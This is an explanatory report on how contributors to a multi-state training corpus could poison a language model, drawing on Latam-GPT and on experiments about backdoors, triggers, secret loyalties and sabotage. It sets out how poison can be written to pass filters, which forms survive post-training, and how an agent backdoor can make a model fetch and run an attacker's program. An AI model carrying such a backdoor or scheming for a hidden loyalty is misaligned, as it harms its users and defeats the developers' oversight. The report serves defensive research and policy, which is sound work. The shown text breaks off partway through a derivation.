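# Data provenance and poisoning risks in training corpora contributed by several states

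## A training corpus supplied by several states, and what poisoning it means

A large language model learns to write from an enormous body of existing text, its training corpus. Its developers do not program its behaviour line by line, so whoever supplies the text has some influence over how the model behaves. Data poisoning means placing documents in the corpus to change the model's behaviour against its developers' wishes.

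When one company trains a model, it answers for the whole corpus. Several states building a model together would find this harder, because each would supply text from its own archives, courts, universities and broadcasters that the other members could not fully check. Few of them would read the language, or the supplying state's laws would keep foreign inspectors out. Each such state, or a body acting for it, is a *contributor*, and everything the contributors supply is the *joint corpus*. No group of states has yet built a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) in this way. The experimental evidence on poisoning comes almost entirely from models with a single developer, and the practical experience of pooling text across borders comes from smaller regional projects.

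### Latam-GPT and its European counterparts

The closest existing case is Latam-GPT, a language model for Latin America and the Caribbean that Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) began in October 2023. The team asked ministries, libraries, universities and foundations for text. According to *ILIA 2025* (2025), a regional index of AI development, the project gathered more than eight terabytes of plain text and signed agreements with over 40 institutions and individuals in 12 countries. Much of this text is material that states keep. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025) gives the examples of court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia.

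The partners themselves supplied a little over 900 gigabytes, far less than eight terabytes. That amounted to about 200 billion tokens. (A token is a word, part of a word or symbol that a model reads as one unit, and averages about four characters in Spanish.) Web text and other collaborative data brought the pool to 4.5 trillion tokens, of which the partners supplied less than 5%.

CENIA built its model by taking Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta had already trained, and training it further on about 297 billion tokens. That figure comes from the official model card, which StudioRose95 copied in *aaaaaaaaaaaaa*, a page on Hugging Face. The card credits more than 75 institutions and covers 20 countries. Rivero (2026), in *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities*, counted 33 institutional alliances and 15 participating countries. These may be counts of different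 things. According to the card, a catalogue of sources will follow later. Without one, outsiders cannot tell which institution supplied which documents.

Europe's nearest equivalents involve many languages or many organisations, but not many supplying states. Spain's *ALIA 40b* was trained on text in 35 European languages, but one builder chose the sources. Partway through training, the builder replaced one large web collection, Colossal OSCAR, with another, FineWeb-Edu, without having to consult anyone. A joint project that dropped a member's contribution would have a diplomatic problem. According to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), OpenGPT-X divided its work among ten organisations, all German, with separate packages for data filtering, training and evaluation.

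Latam-GPT is therefore the better guide to how state-held text would reach a joint model, but a poor guide to security. The cleaning its team describes targets duplicates, bias, offensive content and personal data, but not deliberately poisoned text.

### One document's route into the model

*ILIA 2025* reports that, according to Omar Florez, who leads pretraining at Latam-GPT, much of the project's material is missing from the public web and no other model has used it. That makes the material valuable but hard to check. If a contributor delivers a copy of a web page, another member can often fetch the page and compare. But if staff at a provincial archive scan a ten-page court ruling and use software to turn the scan into plain text, the ruling may exist nowhere else in digital form, and the contributor holds the only original.

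Next, someone cleans the text by stripping out page headers, deleting duplicates and removing names and other personal details. At Latam-GPT, a central data team handles the anonymising. A state with strict privacy laws might insist on anonymising its data itself before anything leaves the country. It would then have edited a large part of its delivery for good reasons, and an additional edit meant to poison the corpus would not stand out.

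The contributor then hands the files to whoever runs the training, normally under a contract. AI Singapore, which builds the Southeast Asian model SEA-LION, requires contracts for most outside contributions, according to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*. A contract names the supplier, and a hash (a short digital fingerprint of a file) can confirm that a file is exactly the one the supplier sent, but neither shows whether the ruling's text is what the judge wrote.

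The operator merges the deliveries and decides how much weight each part gets. *ALIA 40b* halved the amount of English and program code in its training data and doubled the amount of Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque. A joint project would have the same reason to boost its smaller languages, which the fewest outside reviewers can read. If the ruling were poisoned, this balancing could double its weight in training.

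Filters remove spam, near-copies and low-quality text before or after the merge. They have to be automatic because there are too many documents for staff to read. The Data Observatory, a Chilean foundation, processed more than a billion for Latam-GPT.

If the ruling stays in the corpus, it is used in *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, which uses raw text. Software splits the ruling into roughly 5,000 tokens. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers used to compute those probabilities, so that the token that actually follows becomes slightly more likely. Latam-GPT has 70 billion parameters. Training on the ruling slightly changes many of them, and these changes are mixed with those from every other document, so an engineer who later finds a problem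 with the ruling cannot simply delete it from the model.

*Post-training* covers the later stages that turn this text predictor into an assistant or agent. Developers train it on example conversations, and many also have people rate its answers and then reinforce the kinds of answer that score well. An old court ruling would rarely appear at this stage. But a contributor might supply example conversations in its own language as well as archives, and its data could then affect the model both before and during post-training.

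### A harmless backdoor, and how to count poison

Suppose someone slips a batch of invented rulings into the delivery. They read like real rulings, except that the text switches to a recipe for plum jam whenever Judge Ottoline Quince appears. A model that has learned this pattern answers questions about contract law normally, but gives the recipe when a prompt mentions Judge Quince.

The rulings are *poisoned documents*. The name is the *trigger*, and the implanted behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present is a *backdoor*. Testers who never type the name will see nothing odd, however long they test. A trigger can also be a situation. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, give the example of a coding model that introduces security flaws only when it infers from its surroundings that it is working on US government software.

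Poisoning can be measured by the number of poisoned documents or by the *poisoning rate*, which is their share of the whole corpus, in documents or in tokens. One corpus can contain more poisoned documents than another and still have a lower poisoning rate. A hundred fake rulings of 5,000 tokens each come to 500,000 tokens, which would be about 0.00017% of Latam-GPT's 297 billion training tokens but about 0.00001% of the full pool of 4.5 trillion. Experiments so far suggest that the number matters more than the rate in determining whether a backdoor works, with 250 documents enough for a simple backdoor in models of quite different sizes. A large joint corpus may therefore get little protection from dilution.

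### Subversion and sabotage

An attacker may poison the corpus to implant malicious behaviour in the model that serves their own ends, which Banerjee and Aarne call *subversion*, or to degrade the model's capabilities or efficiency, which they call *sabotage*.

They regard sabotage as relatively easy to detect, since capability tests and performance monitoring will show the loss. In a joint project, these checks would probably reveal the loss but might not identify its cause. In one comparison in *Local Knowledge at a Price*, a researcher's post about Latam-GPT, the model scored below the Llama model it started from on all but one benchmark. Its strengths lay in knowledge of Latin American culture. Nothing in these results points to sabotage. Further training on regional text can reduce a model's general ability, and a saboteur could use that explanation to conceal deliberate damage.

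Subversion varies in severity. The mildest form is a steady political slant, which worries Banerjee and Aarne least because evaluators can detect it by asking enough political questions. A backdoor is harder to find because it stays dormant until its trigger appears. They consider the most severe form to be a *secret loyalty*, where the model schemes for the attacker's interests across many situations without needing a trigger. When they wrote, they judged that models lacked the awareness and agency for this but might soon acquire them. They were also unsure whether poisoned pretraining data could produce a loyalty this precise.

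Political slant may be the least dangerous of these, but for a group of states it is the most awkward. National archives carry national points of view. Latam-GPT exists to move a model's answers towards the region that supplied the text, and nobody calls that poisoning. Whether a slanted document counts as poison depends on what the other members agreed to accept, so a project that never settled the question would have no good way to resolve an accusation of poisoning. Backdoors are easier to judge, because it is hard to think of a legitimate reason for a contributor to hide one.

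### What a contributor can do that an outsider cannot

Outsiders can already poison models. In 2025 a security researcher who goes by "Pliny the Liberator" placed malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its R1 model on them, and users could then get past the model's safety guardrails. Banerjee and Aarne cite the case as proof that one person can poison a model without access to the developer. They call the method "spray and pray" and note that the outsider cannot control whether the developer collects the text, whether the filters let it through, or whether it has the intended effect.

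A contributor avoids much of this uncertainty because the operator has agreed to take its documents, so it doesn't rely on a web crawler to find them. The documents must still pass the filters, but the contributor may know how those work. Banerjee and Aarne note that insiders who can examine a filter can write poison to pass it, and they recommend keeping filters confidential and splitting the knowledge among separate teams. That advice fits a company better than a partnership. Members will want to know why the operator rejected a tenth of their national library, and some of their own engineers will probably work on the filters. Openness has real benefits, but it also makes filters harder to keep confidential. Patricia Díaz, a lawyer who advises Latam-GPT, counts access to both the initial and the filtered datasets among the project's strengths. Anyone who compares the two can learn a good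 deal about what the filters let through.

Post-training data is usually private, and Banerjee and Aarne treat access to it as mostly limited to insiders, except through user feedback, which attackers can manipulate by rewarding the answers they want. According to the OECD's *Latam‑GPT* (2026), an entry in its database of AI policies, the project's activities include collecting user interactions to improve future versions. A state with many users, real or fake, could try to influence those versions this way without altering the data it officially contributes.

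A contributor whose name is on the files has a reason not to poison them. Banerjee and Aarne think the risk of exposure restrains states, which face diplomatic repercussions and retaliation if caught. But the name only identifies the supplier, who may not have written the poison. The contributor can reply that hackers got into its archive, or that a contractor padded the delivery with text from the web, and the reply may be true. If a member state had gathered the same public code that DeepSeek did, it would have passed on a stranger's poison in good faith. A hostile third country might even prefer to go through a trusted member's archive, because that member would then take the blame.

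The threat includes honest contributors with poor security as well as dishonest ones, and the other members may never learn which kind they are dealing with. A check that relies on a contributor's good intentions fails if the contributor is dishonest, and one that relies on its knowledge of its own data fails in both cases. Honest members also have reason to want outside checks, since they may be the first who need to be cleared of suspicion. Banerjee and Aarne call for closer scrutiny of all externally sourced data, but concede that more research is needed on how a supplier could credibly assure a buyer that its data is sound.

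### What proposals for a joint frontier model say about data

Published plans for joint frontier projects cover chips and money in far more detail than data. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. Belfield lists chips, talent, data and energy as the resources that frontier training needs, and suggests that allies could contribute chips (the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan), talent (Britain and Canada) and energy (Canada, France and Scandinavia). He does not assign any ally the role of supplying data. If the companies in the partnership supplied nearly all of the text, state contributors would pose less of a problem, but the model would be trained on less of the allies' own material.

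*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that mid-sized AI powers build a frontier model together, and lists pooled data as one of the three main advantages of doing so. Most of the text would still come from the public internet. Members would add proprietary national datasets and, in some cases, data from their industries, and would share the cost of cleaning and expert labelling.

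Two of the memo's suggestions would make poisoning harder to control. The first is to let members contribute data instead of money or computing power, with access to the model scaled to what they bring. This gives every member a reason to contribute more data, and the easiest data to add is scraped web text, which is also the easiest for third parties to poison. The second is federated learning, in which each country's computing centre trains on its own data and sends the others only the resulting model updates. States keep full control of their sensitive datasets, but the model is then affected by documents that the other members never see.

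Abecassis and colleagues warn that foreign computing providers outside the partnership might end up "injecting vulnerabilities or manipulating model behavior", and they advise members to use as little foreign-owned computing as they can. A member that supplies training text could do the same kind of damage, but the memo contains no procedure for members to check one another's data.

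## How many poisoned documents implant a behaviour

Members who cannot read one another's data can still limit how much of it they accept. They could agree, without accusing anyone, that no state may supply more than, say, 5% of the joint corpus, and this rule would be easy to write and check. If a backdoor requires a fixed percentage of the corpus to be poisoned, a low enough cap keeps every contributor below the threshold. But if it requires a fixed number of documents, the cap offers little protection, because almost any useful contribution is large enough to hold them. Until October 2025, research on poisoned pretraining data mostly assumed that a backdoor required a fixed percentage.

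### The percentage assumption

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the pretraining data, a share they argued an outsider could plausibly reach. Earlier research had estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia just before a snapshot. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of one open pretraining corpus, so tampering there alone could poison about 0.27% of that corpus.

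The team trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. It then applied two kinds of post-training: supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and direct preference optimisation, in which it learns to favour the better of two answers. Three of the four attacks were backdoors, in which a trigger would make the model produce gibberish, repeat its (possibly confidential) prompt, or comply with a harmful request. The fourth had no trigger and was meant to make the model favour one product over another, or present a false claim as true, for every user.

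Three of the four attacks left a measurable effect after post-training. The exception was the backdoor for harmful requests. Its trigger still disrupted the model's answers, often making them incoherent, but didn't make them more unsafe than a clean model's. The gibberish backdoor was the strongest, working on up to 100% of triggered prompts in some models. It still worked at a poisoning rate of 0.001%.

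However, every model in this experiment saw the same 100 billion tokens. Cutting the poisoning rate tenfold also cut the number of poisoned documents tenfold, so the results could not show which of the two mattered. It would be reassuring if the rate mattered, because 0.1% of a trillion-token corpus is a billion tokens, and few attackers could place that much text unnoticed.

### 250 documents and a gibberish backdoor

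In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the corpus by holding the number fixed while the corpus grew. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each size was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio called Chinchilla-optimal because it makes good use of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus and repeated every combination three times.

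The team chose the gibberish backdoor because it shows up in a model straight after pretraining. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then the trigger, then a run of random tokens. To test a model, the team gave it 300 passages with and without the trigger and measured the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity measures how improbable a text's tokens are on average, so gibberish has a higher perplexity than fluent text. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to choosing blindly among 50 equally likely tokens at each step. The team considered an attack successful if the trigger raised the average perplexity of the outputs by more than 50, so the test does not count individual attempts.

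The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the corpus for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The smallest model's poisoning rate was about 22 times the largest model's, yet it picked up the backdoor last and most weakly of the four, according to charts published with the study by Anthropic, the AI company that ran it with two British institutes. This suggests that the percentage of poisoned data did not determine how strongly the attack affected a model.

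Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with this when their poisoning rates are converted into tokens. Their gibberish backdoor clearly worked at rates from 0.001% (a million tokens), but they did not report clear success at 0.0001% (100,000 tokens). Souly and colleagues failed with 100 documents (about 170,000 tokens) and succeeded with 420,000 tokens. The agreement is rough because the two experiments used different documents and only the earlier one included post-training, but in both the threshold was somewhere in the hundreds of thousands of tokens.

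Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could cancel the dilution and explain why the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant while the clean text grows twentyfold. That cannot be the whole explanation, because when they kept the model's size fixed and quadrupled its corpus, from half the standard amount to double, the backdoor still appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents. Another likely reason is that clean documents do not contain the trigger, so however many the model reads, none trains it to follow the trigger with normal text.

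Dilution does matter for some kinds of learning. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, repeating each item up to 256 times. They trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on these corpora, and the models memorised the same item better from the smaller one. The study tested recall of particular texts, whereas a backdoor is one simple rule that a model learns from hundreds of different documents. But the larger corpus was also about 22 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount for the smaller model, while Souly and colleagues used at most twice the optimal amount. Developers often train well past the optimum, so the number of poisoned documents needed may not stay constant for their models.

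### Other behaviours and later stages of training

Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, because gibberish is a crude behaviour. To save computing, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a copy its developers had saved halfway through training. For this backdoor they could report an *attack success rate*, the share of triggered tests in which the implanted behaviour appears, and they counted each output separately with no allowance for repeated attempts. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, runs that had seen the same number of poisoned samples had similar success rates.

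A model updates its parameters after each batch of text, and when many poisoned samples shared a batch, the attack needed more of them in total. The team suspects that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data to learn the behaviour, but did not test this. Ordinary shuffling of a joint corpus would therefore help the attacker, because it scatters the poisoned samples randomly.

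CENIA built Latam-GPT by further training a finished model on regional text, and another of the Pythia experiments is similar. Souly and colleagues poisoned Pythia roughly a quarter of the way through its training, halfway through and almost at the end, using the same learning rate each time. All three copies learned the backdoor within four fully poisoned batches, so having trained on more clean data beforehand did not make the model harder to poison.

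The same pattern held in fine-tuning. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the German backdoor, success passed 80% with somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole set had 1,000 examples, 10,000 or 100,000. For that last experiment, the team fitted a formula in which $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ the number of poisoned examples:

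$$\text{success rate} \approx \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

Solving for $\beta$ leaves $n$ inside a logarithm of a logarithm, so going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 adds only about five to the number of poisoned examples needed for any given success rate. The formula's shape is more useful than its exact values. It predicts an 80% success rate at 32 to 37 poisoned examples, well below what the runs needed, and Souly and colleagues caution that many other formulas would fit.

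These fine-tuning figures matter if contributors supply example conversations as well as archives. Fifty to ninety documents is a very small delivery. The number needed also depends on choices the contributor does not control, such as the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the model's parameters. Raising it cut the number from 90 examples to 20.

### What wears a backdoor away

Further training on clean text can weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training the poisoned Pythia models this way, the German backdoor weakened slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison, though they could not find a rule for this. In fine-tuning, when all the poison came first, 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero. Wei and colleagues likewise found that models can forget material they saw early and never again.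 Text used late in training is followed by less clean data, so a joint project has reason to consider when it uses each contribution.

Souly and colleagues also simulated safety training, using German questions with English answers. This almost eliminated the backdoor in Pythia, and between 50 and 100 such examples greatly weakened it in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the researchers chose these examples knowing that the backdoor produced unwanted German. Ordinary safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, so it may counter a backdoor that makes them comply with such requests, as it did for Zhang and colleagues. Developers would not think to write examples against an arbitrary behaviour, such as giving a plum jam recipe after a judge's name. Souly and colleagues say they did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training.

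### An agent that runs a hostile command

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more damaging behaviour, a backdoor meant to make an agent issue a command that fetches a program from the attacker's server and runs it. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, with 0.1% poison, then turned each into an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands on a computer. Post-training used clean data and covered supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, in which the agent practised tasks and was rewarded for solving them.

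The study compared two triggers. The rare one was a string of unusual punctuation that an attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent would read it. The ordinary one was any file path containing a particular company's name, which would occur naturally on that company's machines. Each test allowed 32 attempts and counted as a success if the command appeared in at least one. On that measure, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command on 92.7% of prompts with the ordinary trigger and 10.5% with the rare one, averaged over three training runs. In single attempts, the figures were 50.9% and 1.8%.

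Allowing 32 attempts is reasonable for an agent that will meet the trigger many times, but it makes a weak backdoor look stronger than it is. The ordinary trigger is more worrying for a group of states, because a backdoor triggered by a path or office name that occurs only on one government's machines would stay dormant in everyone else's tests. Standard benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning in the experiment either. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5%, against 58.3% for the clean model.

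Success depended heavily on how the documents expressed the rule. Some showed sample conversations in which an assistant met the trigger and replied with the command. Others stated the connection in ordinary technical prose, like system documentation. After post-training, the sample conversations had almost no effect on the 4-billion-parameter model, with 3.2% success for the ordinary trigger and 0.0% for the rare one. All the higher figures come from the technical prose. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training overwrites a habit of replying more easily than something the model has learned as fact. A filter for suspicious dialogue would therefore miss the more effective kind of poison.

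This backdoor took far more than 250 documents. Hu and colleagues equate a 0.01% poisoning rate with 50,000 documents, so their main experiments, at 0.1%, used roughly 500,000. When they used only 250, the attack success rate was 0.0% at all three model sizes, even with 32 attempts. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the success rate was 1.4% in a single run of the 4-billion-parameter model.

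Document counts exaggerate the difference, because Hu and colleagues' documents averaged about 200 tokens and Souly and colleagues' averaged 1,680. At those lengths, 2,500 of Hu and colleagues' documents contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents.

| Study and behaviour | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Share of corpus | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
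| Souly and colleagues: gibberish, 13B model | 250 | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Perplexity up by more than 200, before post-training |
| Hu and colleagues: hostile command, rare trigger, 4B model | 2,500 | about 500,000 | 0.0005% | 1.4% of prompts in 32 attempts, one run |
| Hu and colleagues: hostile command, rare trigger, 4B model | about 500,000 | about 100 million | 0.1% | 10.5% of prompts in 32 attempts |
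| Hu and colleagues: hostile command, ordinary trigger, 4B model | about 500,000 | about 100 million | 0.1% | 92.7% of prompts in 32 attempts |

About half a million tokens reliably produced gibberish but barely produced a hostile command. Because the threshold depends on the behaviour, the trigger, the length and style of the documents, and the training that follows, it is a mistake to quote 250 as the number of documents that poisons a model or to treat 0.1% as a minimum.

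It is also unclear whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the corpus governs this more complicated backdoor. The main runs all used the same amount of text, so number and share rose together, as they had for Zhang and colleagues. A few side runs changed the size of the corpus. With the rare trigger, 50,000 documents gave 20.8% success in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, but only 0.8% in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. This is weak evidence of dilution because these were single runs, and even at the full dose, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's results with the rare trigger ranged from 0.3% to 9.4% across three repeats.

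### From a web comment to a training corpus

An outsider must first get the poisoned documents into the corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely someone is to do this by leaving comments on other people's websites. The researchers simulated each stage using pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, and posted nothing on real sites.

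About 3.4% of the pages had a comment section. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the simulated comments. Of the pages, 28.8% passed a set of simple rules, 40.4% of those passed a filter for English, and 47.1% of the remainder passed a quality filter, so 5.5% passed all three. Multiplying 3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5% gives a 0.13% chance that an attempted comment ends up in the training data. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the corpus would have to try about 190,000, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting.

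A contributor skips the first two stages. If its delivery went through filters as harsh as these, it would need to submit about 4,500 documents for 250 to remain in the corpus, and well-written official prose would probably pass at a higher rate than web pages with comments. In discussing the 250-document result, Anthropic says attackers are limited mainly by the difficulty of getting their text into the training data at all. A contributor has a great many guaranteed pages, and Anthropic notes that an attacker with just one could simply make it longer.

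Some developers have another model rewrite web text into cleaner prose before training, and Graf and colleagues tested how this affects poisoned documents. Only 1.2% of the documents with random characters kept their poison, so rewriting would probably have stopped the gibberish attack. The poison survived in 65.3% of the documents claiming that one company's product was better than another's. Other poison in fluent prose, like the most effective documents in Hu and colleagues' study, may well survive too. A joint project would also have trouble using this defence on state archives, because texts such as statutes need to keep their exact wording.

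### Why larger models kept less in one study and more in another

Graf and colleagues then tested whether comments of this kind would change a model. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on text containing comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, without using a trigger. They compared the probabilities a model gave to two sentences that were identical except that the company names were swapped, so the test did not involve repeated attempts.

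Before post-training, poisoning at a 0.1% rate raised the share of cases in which the model preferred the favoured company by about 19 to 21 percentage points at every model size. The larger models trained on proportionally more text, so the lower rates provide another test of whether the effect depends on the amount of poison or its share of the training data. A rate of 0.01% gave the smallest model about 260,000 poisoned tokens and a shift of 9.5 points. A rate of 0.001% gave the 709-million-parameter model about 280,000 poisoned tokens and a shift of 11.1 points. The effects were similar even though the rates differed tenfold, which suggests that the absolute amount of poison also matters for a preference with no trigger.

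Post-training removed most of the shift, especially in the larger models. At the 0.1% rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after supervised fine-tuning, while the two largest kept less than 15%. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the attack success rate after post-training rose with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7%, with the ordinary trigger and 32 attempts.

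The most important difference between the two studies may be whether post-training affects the implanted behaviour. A preference between carmakers has no trigger, so clean conversations that teach the model to give balanced answers can weaken it. A backdoor avoids this because the clean examples do not contain its trigger. In Hu and colleagues' study, supervised fine-tuning even made the backdoor more effective, by teaching the model to issue commands. With the ordinary trigger, the backdoor's success rate in the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 30.2% before fine-tuning to 92.0% after it.

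The form of the poison probably matters too. Graf and colleagues' comments mostly imitated questions and answers, so they were closer to the sample conversations, whose effects faded in Hu and colleagues' models, than to the prose, whose effects lasted. The lenient count of one success in 32 attempts is at most a partial explanation, because single-attempt success also rose with model size, from 0.7% to 50.9%. The ranges of model size barely overlap, so both trends could be true of the models tested, though possibly neither holds for much larger ones.

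Even for preferences, the evidence is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that implanted preferences lasted through post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Nobody has yet varied the trigger, the style of the poison and the post-training one at a time across a wide range of model sizes. Until someone does, claims that larger models are easier or harder to poison overstate the evidence.

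### What a cap on each state's share would do

If a joint corpus were as large as Latam-GPT's full pool of 4.5 trillion tokens, a cap of 5% per state would let each contributor supply up to 225 billion tokens. The 420,000 tokens behind the gibberish backdoor would be about one in every 535,000 of those, and the 100 million tokens in Hu and colleagues' main experiments would be one in 2,250. A cap of 0.1% would still allow each state 4.5 billion tokens, 45 times the larger amount. To exclude even the smaller amount, the members would have to limit each state to about 84 court rulings of 5,000 tokens each, which is too little text for a joint corpus.

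If an attacker had to poison 0.1% of the same corpus, they would need 4.5 billion tokens, and a strict cap would be a serious obstacle. Some attacks may still require a fixed share of the corpus, since the side runs by Hu and colleagues and the memorisation results from Wei and colleagues do not rule out dilution. But a project cannot rely on that, because at least one backdoor has worked at a poisoning rate of 0.00016%.

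A cap can also slightly increase the risk. Limiting every state to 5% requires at least 20 suppliers where five might have been enough, and each of the 20 can deliver enough text for a backdoor. A small contribution is not automatically safe either. It gives reviewers less to read, so a random audit is more likely to find 250 poisoned documents, but *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes poison that survived 11 defences applied to the data itself.

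A cap is still useful for other reasons. It stops one country's archives from dominating what the model learns about the world, and it may limit sabotage by sheer volume, since general quality can depend on the share of bad text. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies this relationship. Against backdoors, members would do better to set targets in absolute numbers, because a filter that catches 95% of poisoned documents still leaves 250 if a contributor plants 5,000.

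### What remains untested at frontier scale

The largest model in any of these experiments had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Llama 3, an older model, was trained on about 15 trillion. No experiment has come close to testing whether 250 documents would still suffice at that scale, where they would make up about 0.000003% of the corpus. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern continues in larger models or applies to more harmful behaviours. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as the models they tested, because the attack's success rate had not levelled off at 4 billion parameters, but they call the effect of scale an open question.

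The behaviours tested so far are also simple. Even the hostile command was one fixed string. Hu and colleagues did not show that poison could teach an agent to adapt its attack to the machine it is on, or to slip a different subtle flaw into each program it writes. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, cautions that a backdoor researchers built on purpose is no evidence that any particular released model has one. A member that accuses another of poisoning will therefore need evidence beyond laboratory results.

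Modern training recipes often include an intermediate stage in which developers give extra weight to their best text, and Hu and colleagues note that nobody knows how poisoned documents affect a model at that point. This gap matters especially for a joint project because court rulings, textbooks and library holdings are the sort of material an operator would save for this later stage.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could plant harmless backdoors of their own in large pretraining runs, at several poisoning rates, and check which ones remain in the finished model. A group of states could agree on such a test in advance, with triggers known only to the people running it, to learn how much poisoned data it takes to implant a backdoor under the group's own training recipe.

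## Contributions that make the joint model less capable

Very few documents can be enough to create a backdoor, but text meant to make a model less capable has to compete with sound documents on the same subject. A saboteur therefore needs to supply a sizeable share of the training data, and a cap on each state's contribution helps against this kind of sabotage.

A contributor that damages the joint model also damages its own copy. General sabotage would be an odd choice for a member that plans to rely on the model, though less odd for one that has a better model at home and wants its partners to fall behind. A saboteur would lose much less by damaging the model only in a single field where it doesn't need the model's help.

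### Bad data with an innocent explanation

The provincial archive that scans court rulings, for example, could deliver *junk*, such as pages that the scanning software has turned into strings of misread characters. It could deliver *subtly false* text, with a few dates, sums or legal citations changed. It could pad the delivery with *near-copies*, such as thousands of eviction orders that differ only in the names. Or it could *withhold* its best material, sending rulings from the 1970s and keeping back those from the last ten years.

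All of these happen without ill will. Old scans are hard to read, and a 1 is easily misread as a 7. Courts issue thousands of nearly identical orders. A state may leave out recent rulings because of privacy law, or because nobody has paid to anonymise them.

A single quality score would not separate these cases. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman, 2025) proposes a measure that adds up penalties for noise, narrow coverage, repetition and machine-generated text, then converts the total into a quality score between 0 and 1. Two deliveries can get the same score for different reasons, and the score does not indicate intent.

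### How the damage grows with the share of bad text

In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan measured general damage directly by comparing the perplexity of poisoned and clean models on clean text held back from training. They trained models of five sizes, from 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters, on 8.7 to 39.9 billion tokens of mostly English web text. Each poisoned model had a clean counterpart with the same architecture, number of training tokens and learning schedule. The poison was either random characters or French translations of English documents.

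The relative rise in perplexity, $\Delta$, roughly followed a power law in the poisoning rate $\varepsilon$, counted in tokens:

$$\Delta = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

$C$ sets the overall scale of the damage, and $a$ sets how fast the damage shrinks as the poisoning rate falls. Halving the poisoning rate halves the damage if $a$ is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if $a$ is 2.

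When the team compared models at the end of a standard training budget, $C$ and $a$ were both higher in the larger ones. A higher $C$ makes any given poisoning rate more harmful, while a higher $a$ makes low rates matter less. Suppose, with invented values, that a small model has $C = 1$ and $a = 1$ and a large one has $C = 3$ and $a = 1.5$. At a poisoning rate of 20%, perplexity rises by 20% in the small model and 27% in the large one. At 1%, it rises by 1% in the small model and only 0.3% in the large one. Larger models may therefore be more sensitive to bad data at high poisoning rates but less sensitive at low ones.

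The value of $a$ also changed during training, falling from near 1 in the smaller models and rising from near 1 in the larger ones.

### Why the exponent ought to be 2, and isn't

A simple argument predicts $a = 2$ for every model. Picture the training loss (the logarithm of perplexity, which training tries to reduce) as a valley, with a fully trained model at the bottom. A little poison shifts the bottom sideways by a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$. Near the bottom of a smooth valley, height grows with the square of the distance, so the damage grows with $\varepsilon^2$. In symbols,

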